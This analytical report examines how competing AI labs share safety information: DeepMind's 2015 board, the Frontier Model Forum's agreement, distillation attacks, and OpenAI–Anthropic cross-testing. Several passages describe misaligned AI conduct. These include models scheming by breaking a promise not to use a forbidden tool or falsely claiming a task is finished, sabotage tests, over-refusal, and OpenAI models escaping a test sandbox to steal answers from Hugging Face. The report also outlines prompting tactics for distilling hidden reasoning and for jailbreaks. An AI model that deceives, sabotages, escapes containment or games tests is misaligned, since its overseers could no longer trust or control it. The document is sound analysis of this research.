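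In June, according to The Verge's list of trial exhibits, Altman sent a fuller plan. Its stated mission was to "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", according to Tech Emails, an archive of the correspondence. According to The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk*, Altman wanted a small elite team under five leaders, including himself and Musk, and a way of paying people that would avoid conflicts of interest, and Musk agreed to the whole plan.

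By November they were working out the details. In an email that OpenAI has published, Altman proposed a board that would again have five members. He, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher at Google, would elect the other two from outside. The board would have to consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes that message and one from 8 December in which Musk says the whole point of the launch announcement is to attract top talent.

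OpenAI launched that month. Fortune (2015) named both Musk and Hoffman among its founders. According to Fortune (2023), Sutskever joined for a salary of $1.9 million and a large signing bonus, and Musk recalls that Page felt betrayed and refused to see him any more. DeepMind evidently had information about OpenAI too, since Altman expected it to act on what it knew of OpenAI's recruits. He warned Musk that DeepMind would make all of them "massive counteroffers tomorrow" and suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, as The Verge (2024) reports.

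### Whether the meeting helped OpenAI

The meeting sped up OpenAI only if Musk or Hoffman learned something there, acted on it, and could not soon have learned it another way. Mallaby's passage supports only the claim that they heard DeepMind's plans.

The emails contain little sign that anyone acted on those plans. By June Musk and Altman had already agreed on the mission, the kind of team and the number of leaders. The main additions in the autumn were money and named people. Musk justified the larger sum by pointing to Google's and Facebook's spending, which people in the industry could estimate without attending a board meeting. However, people don't always write down where an idea came from, and Musk and Altman presumably also talked.

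Musk also had other ways of learning about DeepMind, since he had invested in it and had known Page for more than a decade. OpenAI hired Sutskever, who had worked at Google and could probably tell it far more about how to build AI than anyone could learn in one meeting. This baseline leakage makes it unlikely that the meeting gave OpenAI much technical help.

News of DeepMind's progress is a better candidate for the sort of information that could have persuaded Musk to promise more money or to launch sooner. In October 2015 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion at the board game Go, a result the company kept quiet until January 2016. Anyone who had heard in August that the work was going well would have known something important that the public did not. There is no evidence, however, that the board discussed Go.

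Musk did respond to DeepMind's progress later, writing some months after OpenAI's launch that DeepMind was "moving very fast" and that he feared OpenAI would not catch up, according to AIChief. OpenAI could also have reasons to hurry that were unrelated to a safety meeting. *Book review* says it released ChatGPT rather hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product.

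The meeting may also have made Musk trust Google even less. In Isaacson's account, Musk decided the board was worthless and so began hosting dinners about how to counter Google. If that is right, the most consequential thing he learned at the SpaceX meeting was how weak DeepMind's safeguards were. A board with real powers might have prevented this loss of trust, but hiding the research plans would not have.

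But Musk's distrust predated the meeting. In 2026 he testified that "the reason OpenAI exists" is that Page called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. Isaacson places that argument at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Musk also told the court that Google had all the money, computers and talent in AI at the time, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. He has told versions of this story for years, which does not make it more reliable, and it suited his lawsuit, which accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning a charitable purpose. The jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), but the verdict is not evidence of what happened at SpaceX.

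Given this evidence, Musk and Altman would very likely have tried to start a laboratory even if the meeting had not happened. It is impossible to say whether it would have opened in December with a billion dollars in backing. Hoffman's role is even less clear, because the emails between Musk and Altman do not show when he became involved or what he passed on.

### The conflict of interest

The May and June emails weaken the case that the meeting led to OpenAI's founding, but they make Musk's position at the meeting look worse. If the meeting took place in August, he had already agreed to help lead a project to build general AI before Google did. An ordinary disclosure rule would have required him to tell Hassabis, who could then have withdrawn the invitation or changed the agenda.

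No such rule is publicly known. Google and DeepMind seem to have chosen the guests for their influence and their concern about AI. Those are sensible qualities to look for in a critic, but someone with both is also unusually likely to fund a rival. Musk thought Google was the wrong company to control AI, and he was rich enough to fund a competitor. Excluding everyone like him would also have weakened the board, since people with no influence could hardly have restrained Google.

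Companies often handle conflicts of interest by asking a director to leave the room for certain items, but that works badly if the conflict touches most of the agenda. Schmidt left Apple's board in 2009, when Google was competing with Apple in so many areas that he would have had to sit out large parts of the board's meetings. The corporate governance adviser Nell Minow told Fortune (2023) that conflicts on AI companies' boards are "unlikely to be mitigated with recusal from particular briefings or votes", because AI affects every part of strategy. Hoffman resigned from OpenAI's board in March 2023 because he wanted to invest in companies whose interests might conflict with the role.

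A safety board needs some facts that a competitor would want, but DeepMind could have asked members to declare, before each meeting, any plan to fund, advise or join a competitor. It could also have kept hiring plans and budgets out of the presentation. A ban on joining a competitor for a year after leaving the board would have offered more protection, but California courts generally refuse to enforce such bans, and Musk might well have turned down a seat on those terms.

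### Oversight after 2015

The board's fate is unclear. Isaacson says it met only once, yet in December 2016 Suleyman was still being asked who sat on it. He declined to say, although he claimed to want the names published, according to Nature World News (2016). The board may have continued without Musk, or it may have existed mostly in name. Secrecy about the members made conflicts of interest harder to catch, because outsiders can't point out that a board member is funding a competitor if they don't know who the members are.

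In 2017 DeepMind opened a research unit on ethics and society, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom among its advisers. Google announced an outside advisory council on AI in March 2019 and dissolved it little more than a week later, after employees objected to one of its members. In 2021 Google ended long-running talks about giving DeepMind more independence. Google had paid $600 million for DeepMind, which was reason enough to keep control of it, so its reluctance need not be traced back to Musk and Hoffman.

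Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* considers a board's membership, responsibilities, legal structure and resources, and whether its decisions bind the company. These choices should affect how much information the members receive. A board that can stop a project needs to know the company's plans, whereas one that only gives advice can often manage with less. If Musk was right that DeepMind's board had no real power, DeepMind took the risk of describing its plans to outsiders and got very little oversight in return.

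Hassabis has since proposed a much larger scheme. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a standards body that would test frontier models before release, overseen by a board with a majority of independent members, including Turing Award winners. The value of that majority would depend heavily on how independence is defined. In August 2015 Musk held no post at Google or DeepMind, and OpenAI did not yet exist, so a definition based only on current jobs would have counted him as independent.

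## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit through which six AI developers, all open competitors, work together on safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the forum's *Publications* page. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to tell one another about certain dangers. They agreed on limits to both what they share and how they use it. By contrast, DeepMind seems to have had no rule about what guests at its board meeting could do with the plans they heard.

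The members also run the forum. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), each has one seat on the board, and most of their representatives work on policy. The forum's revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year. To join, a company must show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale, has a record of safety work, and intends to contribute.

### What members may share

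The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards or corrupt the model. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who is behind an attempt, how it works and what technical traces it leaves.
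- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, or operating without human control.

Alder, the fictional developer from the first section, could therefore send Birch the text of a jailbreak, the internet addresses used by someone who tried to steal its model, or a warning that its next model can guide a novice through making a virus.

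The categories do not include training methods, model size, computing power, prices or release dates, so Alder would have to cut most of the commercially useful lines from its report. They also omit some things that matter for safety, such as plans for future safeguards and proposals to delay a model. The agreement covers near misses only if they involve one of the three listed dangers, even though the forum argues in its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, that voluntary channels suit near misses better than mandatory reporting does.

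The forum has not published the agreement, but the May brief lists nine purposes for which members may use what they receive, all limited to safety and security. Most are defensive, such as detecting attacks, repairing their own systems and preparing for incidents. Two are closer to product work. Members may use the information to improve their safety evaluations, which can involve better ways of drawing out a model's capabilities, and to guide "safety-specific" model development, for instance by generating training data that closes a known safety gap. An engineer who learns a better way to draw out capabilities in a test can't easily forget it when working on a product.

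Without the full text, outsiders can't tell who checks that members keep to these purposes, what happens to a member that doesn't, or whether the staff who read the reports are also allowed to plan products.

### What members have exchanged

The Frontier Model Forum started with material that its members were publishing anyway, so sharing it leaked almost nothing. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, the forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

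By February 2026, members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. Safety protocols don't obviously belong in any of the agreement's three categories, so the exchange may be broader in practice than its outline suggests. The forum also used the shared information to write guidance about dual-use prompts and build datasets for related tests. Dual-use prompts are requests about biology or hacking that could come from either a researcher or an attacker.

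In May the Frontier Model Forum said that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Its executive director, Chris Meserole, gave a similarly general account to a House subcommittee on 4 June. He described a private channel for information about capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats, and counted it among the forum's successes (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

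None of these accounts gives the number of reports, identifies a flaw that several companies fixed, or describes a warning about a capability. The coordination benefit is plausible, since the same jailbreak often works on several models, but outsiders cannot measure it. Some secrecy is unavoidable because the details of an unfixed jailbreak would help attackers, but publishing a yearly count of reports and fixes would not help them.

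### Signs that other labs are copying a model

The Frontier Model Forum's best-known exchange concerns distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Companies often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The forum's February 2026 brief, *Adversarial Distillation*, deals with outsiders who covertly distil a developer's models, usually against its terms of use.

Their main target is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Developers usually hide the full version from customers, so a distiller tries to obtain it indirectly. It can ask the model to show every step of a hard problem, to criticise and improve someone else's reasoning, or to grade an answer and explain the grade in detail. It collects the replies in bulk and trains its own model on them. A developer can't identify a distiller from a single conversation, because all these requests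 also have innocent uses. A student might want the worked steps, and a software company might use one model to grade another.

American companies mostly suspect Chinese labs of copying their models. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, traces the public allegations to January 2025, when OpenAI and Microsoft accused DeepSeek of copying from ChatGPT. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in February 2026. On 6 April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three American companies had begun sharing information through the forum to detect attempts to copy their models.

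The safety argument for this exchange is that a copied model acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier releases the model for anyone to download, nobody can monitor or withdraw it. The companies also have a commercial motive, because the copies compete with their products and are often cheaper or free. This probably made cooperation easier than it would be if reporting a danger only embarrassed the company that reported it. In Senate testimony in April, Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, supported sharing threat intelligence to counter distillation. But she warned against using worries about intellectual property as an excuse not to tell governments and the public about risks.

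Sharing information helps because a distiller can spread its requests across companies. Suppose someone opens 300 accounts at Alder and 300 at Birch, pays for all of them with the same few cards, and uses each account to ask 20 difficult maths questions a day. No single account looks unusual. If the two companies compare payment details, they find 600 linked accounts being used to ask a total of 12,000 questions a day.

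Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites a list of four useful items of data, compiled by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. A competitor could also learn something about the sender's customers or defences from each item.

| Data | How it helps to detect distillation | What it could reveal to a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Account indicators, such as email addresses and payment details | Link accounts that one operator opened at several companies | Who the sender's customers are, including innocent ones |
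| Network origins, such as internet addresses | Show that many accounts connect through the same servers | Where customers are and which resellers they use |
| Behavioural patterns, such as timing and repeated question formats | Expose an operator that has changed its accounts and addresses | What the sender's monitoring looks for, and how heavily customers use the model |
| Hashed prompts | Show that two companies received the same text | Whether the sender's customers submitted a text that the recipient can guess |

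Hashes, which Anthropic used to keep its unfixed software flaws secret, can also hide customers' prompts. If Alder and Birch use the same method, identical prompts produce identical hashes, so the companies can find matches without showing each other what customers wrote. But Birch can still check whether a prompt it suspects is in Alder's list by computing its hash, which works well for short or common prompts. A distiller that varies its wording slightly would also escape detection, because changing one character produces a completely different hash under the usual methods.

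Mistakes do more harm with the other three kinds of data. If Alder wrongly reports a large customer as a distiller, it gives Birch a sales lead and may cause an honest business to lose access to both models. Behavioural patterns carry a further risk, since a distiller that obtained them would know what to avoid.

### Identifying distillation but not countering it

The press described the April arrangement as close cooperation. Bloomberg reported that the companies were uniting to "clamp down" on copying, and Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese 'distillation'* (2026) repeated the news. FDD described an announced plan to detect Chinese copying attempts and report them publicly, although Bloomberg had attributed its story to unnamed people familiar with the matter.

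Two months later, Meserole described something much more limited. In the transcript published in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), Meserole says that antitrust law had forced the forum to be cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation, and that "we have not had a conversation about how to counter it."

The accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Bloomberg's report also concerned detection, and companies can share signs of an attack without responding jointly. Meserole was speaking only for the forum, so the companies may have talked elsewhere. But "teaming up" did not mean a common defence, at least within the forum and until June.

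In practice, identifying distillers is hard to separate from countering them. If Alder sends Birch a list of suspicious accounts and Birch decides on its own to close them, Birch has countered the distiller without any agreement. The legal risk is greater if the two agree to refuse the same customers, which a court could treat as a boycott. It is greater still if they agree to offer their best models only to selected partners for a few months. One company doing this alone achieves little, because a distiller can use a competitor's equally good model. But Just Security warns that doing it together could count as restricting output, which may be illegal per se.

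A company can also act alone. At the same hearing, Google's Sandra Joyce said its staff had in January taken down a network called IPIDEA. The network routed traffic through household internet connections to hide its origin, and more than 500 groups had used it for purposes including distillation.

Antitrust law may not fully explain the forum's caution. FDD notes that a 2014 statement by the federal agencies said sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law, but made an exception for details that reveal business plans or affect prices. Data about a competitor's customers could fall under that exception. Still, a company might not want to hand over such data even if it were legal, and legal risk is an easier reason to give Congress. Just Security acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalry may also play a part, but considers legal fears central. Its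 authors helped develop a bill that would protect this kind of information sharing, so they have a stake in that view.

The forum could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. According to ProMarket, a letter makes later action against the companies much less likely but doesn't rule it out. Just Security objects that the process often takes months, which is too slow for an urgent flaw. The objection is weaker for distillation, which American companies have complained about since January 2025. In February the antitrust agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors. In June Meserole asked for clearer guidance and did not mention applying for a letter.

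Meserole told the subcommittee that foreign developers used to take 12 to 18 months to match leading American models and now take about 4 to 6. He thinks distillation is part of the reason. Just Security reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar but smaller change. Models anyone can download trailed closed ones in cyber ability by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. These figures show that the lead is shrinking, but not how much distillation contributed. Chinese labs also do their own research and read published papers.

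Whatever its exact contribution, distillation is a form of baseline leakage, because the copier learns from a product that the developer sells. It probably leaks far more capability than the forum's reports do. The exchange has not stopped it. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, found that American companies were still warning about it in September. Direct attacks may be easy to stop, but distillers can also buy conversations from third parties. Those conversations may come from ordinary users with genuine accounts, and the data in the table above would be of little help in detecting them.

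### How much each category reveals

Jailbreak reports are the kind of information that competitors can share most freely, because they usually reveal little about the sender's progress. The recipient learns that a certain text defeats certain safeguards, and resistance to jailbreaks is only loosely related to a model's general ability.

New severity ratings make jailbreak reports somewhat more revealing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which is open for public comment until 21 December 2026, scores each jailbreak on the capability it unlocks, how broad that capability is, and how easy the jailbreak is to use and to discover. If Alder reports a jailbreak with a very high score for capability gain, Birch can infer that the model behind the safeguards is good at hacking. Birch could learn the same thing about a released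 model by testing it, so the score leaks new information only if the model is unreleased.

Threat reports reveal more about a company's customers and defences than about its research. A report that thieves tried to copy particular files might show which project the developer values most, but the developer can usually leave out that detail without making the warning less useful.

Information about capabilities of concern is much harder to filter. As with the Mythos announcement, a report that a new model can break into well-defended networks reveals its developer's progress even without a score or a method. The sender could say only that the model had crossed an agreed threshold. This would hide how far the model had exceeded it, but the other five members would still learn that a developer had reached it.

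Ding's model suggests that this will discourage the reports that matter most. In the model, a confidential channel helps because it reaches defenders while rivals remain unaware. The forum's channel is hidden from the public, but every company that receives a report is a rival. A developer with a clear lead therefore has a reason to keep quiet, and it can do so because the agreement is voluntary. The examples in the Frontier Model Forum's progress update are flaws, jailbreaks and protocols, which is consistent with this prediction but doesn't prove it. The forum also says that members have shared the information the agreement covers, and it might not want to publicise a capability warning.

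The forum's annual report describes three tiers for sharing the results of biological tests, which can go to the public, to trusted experts only, or to nobody outside the company. The tiers are meant to balance openness against the risk of helping attackers or attracting their attention. They aren't designed to limit what competitors learn. For example, a Google result that is safe to share with trusted experts at OpenAI could still show OpenAI how far Google's work has progressed.

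No public evidence shows that any member built something faster or changed its plans because of a report shared under the agreement. This is only mildly reassuring, because the reports are secret. Members also learn so much about one another from products, papers and departing staff that a leak through the forum would be hard to identify.

### What companies promise in their own policies

The agreement is voluntary, so it matters whether companies have committed to using it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' published policies for managing catastrophic risks. One of its 65 criteria was whether a company commits to sharing specific information with other developers and governments.

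Seven of the twelve scored 25% or less. Low-scoring policies tended to say that the company "may" share something or "aims to", or mentioned outside bodies only as sources of advice. OpenAI scored 10% because it mentions working with industry and government but doesn't specify what it would tell them. Google DeepMind scored 50% for listing the information it would share but naming the recipients only vaguely. Amazon scored 75% for describing how it would share threat patterns and responses. Anthropic scored 90%, in part for promising to share potential weapons-related capabilities with organisations such as the forum.

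These scores measure companies' promises, not their conduct. OpenAI had signed the forum's agreement, and its threat reports were among the first the forum passed on. Anthropic's score doesn't show that it has ever reported a capability to the forum, and part of the score reflects a promise to notify the US government. Still, the wording of a promise matters when a company least wants to report something, because a developer that has only said it "may" share a dangerous finding can keep it secret without breaking a promise.

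### Who is left out

Half of the twelve companies in that review don't belong to the forum, including the Emirati company G42, which also scored 90% for its sharing commitments. Just Security points out that the forum's members don't include Elon Musk's SpaceXAI or any start-ups or smaller developers. The membership rules exclude most small companies by design, because such companies lack the resources to build or deploy frontier models.

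SpaceXAI's absence weakens the exchange on distillation. If the members become good at closing suspicious accounts, a distiller can move to a capable model whose developer hasn't seen the warnings. SpaceXAI also doesn't receive the members' jailbreaks through the forum, though its users are just as able to misuse them. It isn't publicly known whether SpaceXAI has tried to join.

Many small developers have no large security team, so a shared collection of jailbreaks would probably help them more than it helps Google. They also have less money for the legal advice needed to set up their own exchange. However, a small company trying to catch up has the most to gain from learning what the leaders' unreleased models can do, and each new recipient is another possible source of leaks.

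This is a good reason to keep capability warnings within a small group, but a poor reason to restrict ordinary jailbreak reports. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum said it would try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. Its publication list through July contains no report of a trial. A broader sharing centre that the federal government proposed in 2025 had no start date as of February, according to FDD. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are planning a separate standards body.

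## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, have also tested each other's models. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic ran its in-house safety tests on OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI ran its own on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies published their findings on 27 August, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan*. Customers could already use all six models, and GPT-4o had been available for more than a year.

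### What each company could see

OpenAI (2025) tested the Claude models through the public API, the interface programmers use to send a model questions and receive its answers. Its testers could see what the models wrote but not how Anthropic had built them. Their only special access was that Anthropic relaxed some safeguards outside the model, and OpenAI did the same in return. Such a safeguard is typically a separate program that scans questions and answers and blocks dangerous ones. If it stays on, it may block a question about nerve gas before the model receives it, and the tester learns about the filter instead of the model. The models still had the refusals that each company had trained into them.

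In some ways the testers had less access than they were used to having with their own models. Some of Anthropic's tests depend on prefill, in which the tester writes the start of the model's answer and lets the model continue. OpenAI didn't offer this to outsiders, according to a summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that Anthropic also left out a stronger model, o3-pro, because it didn't work with the API that Anthropic's tools best supported.

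OpenAI's report mentions no special rules on keeping or reusing answers from the other company's models. But as *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) explains, Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product or train competing models without approval, and from reverse engineering the service.

### The results

Anthropic found that o3 was better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4 on most measures, meaning that it more often behaved as its developers and users would want. The other three OpenAI models were much more willing than Claude or o3 to help simulated users make drugs or biological weapons. However, o3 was sometimes too cautious, refusing inappropriately in about 4% of extreme test cases, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

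When OpenAI asked hard factual questions and didn't allow web searches, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of them. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered far more often, but made up more facts. In an easier test, o3 and both Claude models kept a password secret every time.

OpenAI also tested for scheming with 13 scenarios, running each 100 times. In one, an agent must promise not to use a forbidden tool and then gets a strong reason to use it. In another, the agent can falsely claim to have finished an impossible programming task. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 schemed least, and the two companies' models barely differed overall.

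All these scores are for models from 2025, and the comparison wasn't fair even then. OpenAI had developed almost all the scheming scenarios by looking for ones in which its own smaller models schemed, which probably made Claude look better by comparison. An automatic grader made Claude look worse in a jailbreak test, where OpenAI asked 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but staff read a large sample of the failures and concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap. Claude often steered a user towards something harmless where other models refused bluntly, and the grader tended to count this as complying.

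OpenAI found this fault in its own test by running it on a model that behaves differently, which was a modest but real benefit of coordination. VentureBeat quotes a similar argument from Anthropic, that designing such scenarios involves more choices than any single team can explore.

### What could still leak

Neither company learned much about the other's unreleased work, because the models were already public and OpenAI could have bought most of the same access as an ordinary customer. The exercise did not require either company to reveal a model's size, its training methods or the date of the next launch.

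The relaxed filters were the main exception. If Birch tests Alder's model with the filters off, Birch can see how much of the model's safety comes from training and how much from the filters. That might help Birch decide where to focus its own effort. Birch's sales staff could also find the results useful, as they could a jailbreak.

Test methods can also leak from the tester to the developer whose model is being tested, which people are less likely to expect. When OpenAI tests Claude over the API, it sends its questions to Anthropic's servers. Unless a contract or privacy setting prevents it, Anthropic could keep the questions and train Claude to pass the tests. The questions may also contain hints about OpenAI's own models. For one test, OpenAI replayed to Claude conversations in which people had probed particular OpenAI models for weak points. Anyone reading those conversations could guess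 where those models had once failed.

Each company's choice of tests also showed what it was worried about. OpenAI concentrated on conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, made-up facts and scheming. Anthropic looked at flattery, blackmail, whistleblowing and what it called "Bizarre Behavior". But OpenAI seems to have gained little strategic information, because it wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found mostly matched its existing research priorities.

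Much of this was baseline leakage. Both companies published their findings, and OpenAI included many of its test questions in its report. Later in 2025, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* announced Petri, a free tool that uses AI agents to create test situations for other models. In December, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) released Bloom, which measures how often a model shows a behaviour that the researcher specifies. A competitor that learned Anthropic's methods in June would have had them only months before everyone else.

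Distillation was a smaller danger than it may appear. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) calls it an obstacle to such testing, but any paying customer can attempt it, and with questions better suited to it. The jailbreak test produced about 1,200 answers per model, on subjects such as hiding a filthy restaurant kitchen from a health inspector, which would be of little use for training a model to program better.

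### The dispute over access to Claude

On 1 August 2025, after the tests but before the companies published the results, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude. Anthropic spokesman Christopher Nulty said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before the launch of GPT-5. He called this "a direct violation of our terms of service", as Crouse reports.

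OpenAI's Hannah Wong replied that it was "industry standard" to evaluate other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety. She called Anthropic's decision to block access disappointing and noted that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. OpenAI had reportedly connected Claude to internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing, and prompts about child sexual abuse, self-harm and defamation.

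Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but The Decoder reports that the company didn't clarify whether OpenAI would still qualify.

Both companies therefore accepted that a competitor may benchmark Claude, but they disagreed about whether OpenAI had done something else. Nulty's statement doesn't settle this, since OpenAI's engineers might have used Claude Code to help build GPT-5, or given it the same tasks as GPT-5 to see which did better. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to be strict. It had already withdrawn most of its models from Windsurf, a coding company that OpenAI was reportedly planning to buy, and co-founder Jared Kaplan had said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

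### Why the line is hard to police

If Birch sends Alder's model 500 questions about self-harm and counts the refusals, Birch's safety staff can use the count to see whether their own model is too permissive. But its product staff can also use it to see how often Alder's model turns away people with innocent questions, and then offer those people a more helpful model. Alder can't tell from its records how Birch used the count, because they contain the same 500 questions either way.

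If Alder allowed only questions about safety, it would spoil some of the tests, because interpreting them requires some competitive benchmarking. Anthropic used a test called SHADE-Arena, in which an agent has to carry out a harmful side task unnoticed while it does ordinary work. Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's. Anthropic attributed this mainly to the Claude models' greater general skill as agents. After allowing for this difference, it found that o4-mini was relatively effective at sabotage. A tester who can't measure general skill may mistake it for a particular aptitude for sabotage.

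Alder can more easily make rules about who asks the questions and what happens to the answers. It could give named members of Birch's safety staff a separate account, approve a list of tests in advance, forbid Birch to train on the results, and require Birch to report everything it finds. Birch might still show its findings to its product team, but Alder could use them to fix its model. In the 2025 exercise each company received the other's findings, which ordinary benchmarking of a competitor doesn't require.

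### An attempt to repeat the exercise in 2026

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had come close to a second round of testing. *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a bulletin from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes the terms. Earlier in the year, the companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to look for flaws and dangers in each other's models. Each would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

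Ehsan writes that the deal reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it for unknown reasons. He suggests that the risk to trade secrets and the threat of lawsuits make such deals unstable. Trade secrets seem a weak explanation here, since the companies had excluded unreleased models. Liability is more plausible. Elon Musk, who has suggested a similar idea, said a company's liability would be "enormous" if it released a model after a competitor had warned about it. The same reasoning could apply to a company that keeps selling a model after a warning. However, fear of creating written evidence hadn't stopped the two companies from publishing unflattering findings about each other in 2025.

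Cross-testing still has influential supporters. Mustafa Suleyman, who once pressed Google for DeepMind's ethics board and now leads Microsoft's AI work, called it "the smartest safety idea in months".

Either company can test the models the other sells without an agreement, and researchers have continued to publish such tests of frontier models. For example, in 2026 a team writing on Anthropic's science blog used Petri to look for harmful behaviour in simulated workplaces. But without an agreement, the tester has to work with the other company's filters on.

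### Testing models before release

The 2025 exercise leaked little because it came late, which also limited its value. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, so the published findings concerned models that had just been replaced. OpenAI credited GPT-5's improvements partly to its own training methods, and there is no public evidence that either company delayed or withdrew anything because of the tests. The exercise was a sensible first step for two companies that had never done this before, but it was close to useless as a safeguard against releasing a dangerous model.

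If Birch tested Alder's next model a month before launch, Alder could fix what Birch found or postpone the release. Some dangers arise earlier. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes how OpenAI models escaped from a closed environment during an internal hacking test in 2026 and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. A competitor might have warned about that only if it had access during development.

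Alder would give up much more in return. Birch would know about the model and its approximate release date, and could try it on any task the rules allowed. Birch would learn what customers can see on launch day at most a month early, but that could still help it decide what to build next or when to release its own model. Birch's head start could last much longer if Alder delayed the model or never offered it to the public, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview. As with public warnings, a leading developer would have the most to lose.

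Developers have already accepted some of this exposure by working with testers that don't sell competing models. American and British government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and gave the company their findings before its release in December 2024, according to NIST, the American standards agency. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes British methods that have since been used on a pre-release version of Claude.

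Competitors could also share their tests instead of giving each other access to their models. Since Anthropic released Petri, OpenAI has been able to run Anthropic's auditing method on an unreleased model without showing Anthropic anything. This probably provides much of the benefit of a second company's ideas at very little risk. But it isn't an independent check, because OpenAI could train its model to pass and would decide which results to share.

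## Outside evaluators who work for several labs

A developer that wants an independent check can ask an evaluator that doesn't sell a competing model. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests how much AI agents can do on their own and reviews companies' claims about risk. Apollo Research tests whether models scheme or deceive. Both work with several developers, so a few people may see secrets that those developers wouldn't share with each other.

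### Why developers confide in evaluators

Safety claims often depend on facts that a company doesn't want to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of these facts could help malicious actors, while others are commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Anthropic therefore shows them to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can.

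A risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026 shows why this helps. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. Using private figures that readers of the public version could not see, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

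Evaluators had much less access a few years ago. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes METR's website describing such work as informal. By February 2026, METR was assessing Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single month. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to the most capable model it had internally, including the raw reasoning that distillers try hard to obtain. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.

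### How a shared evaluator can carry information

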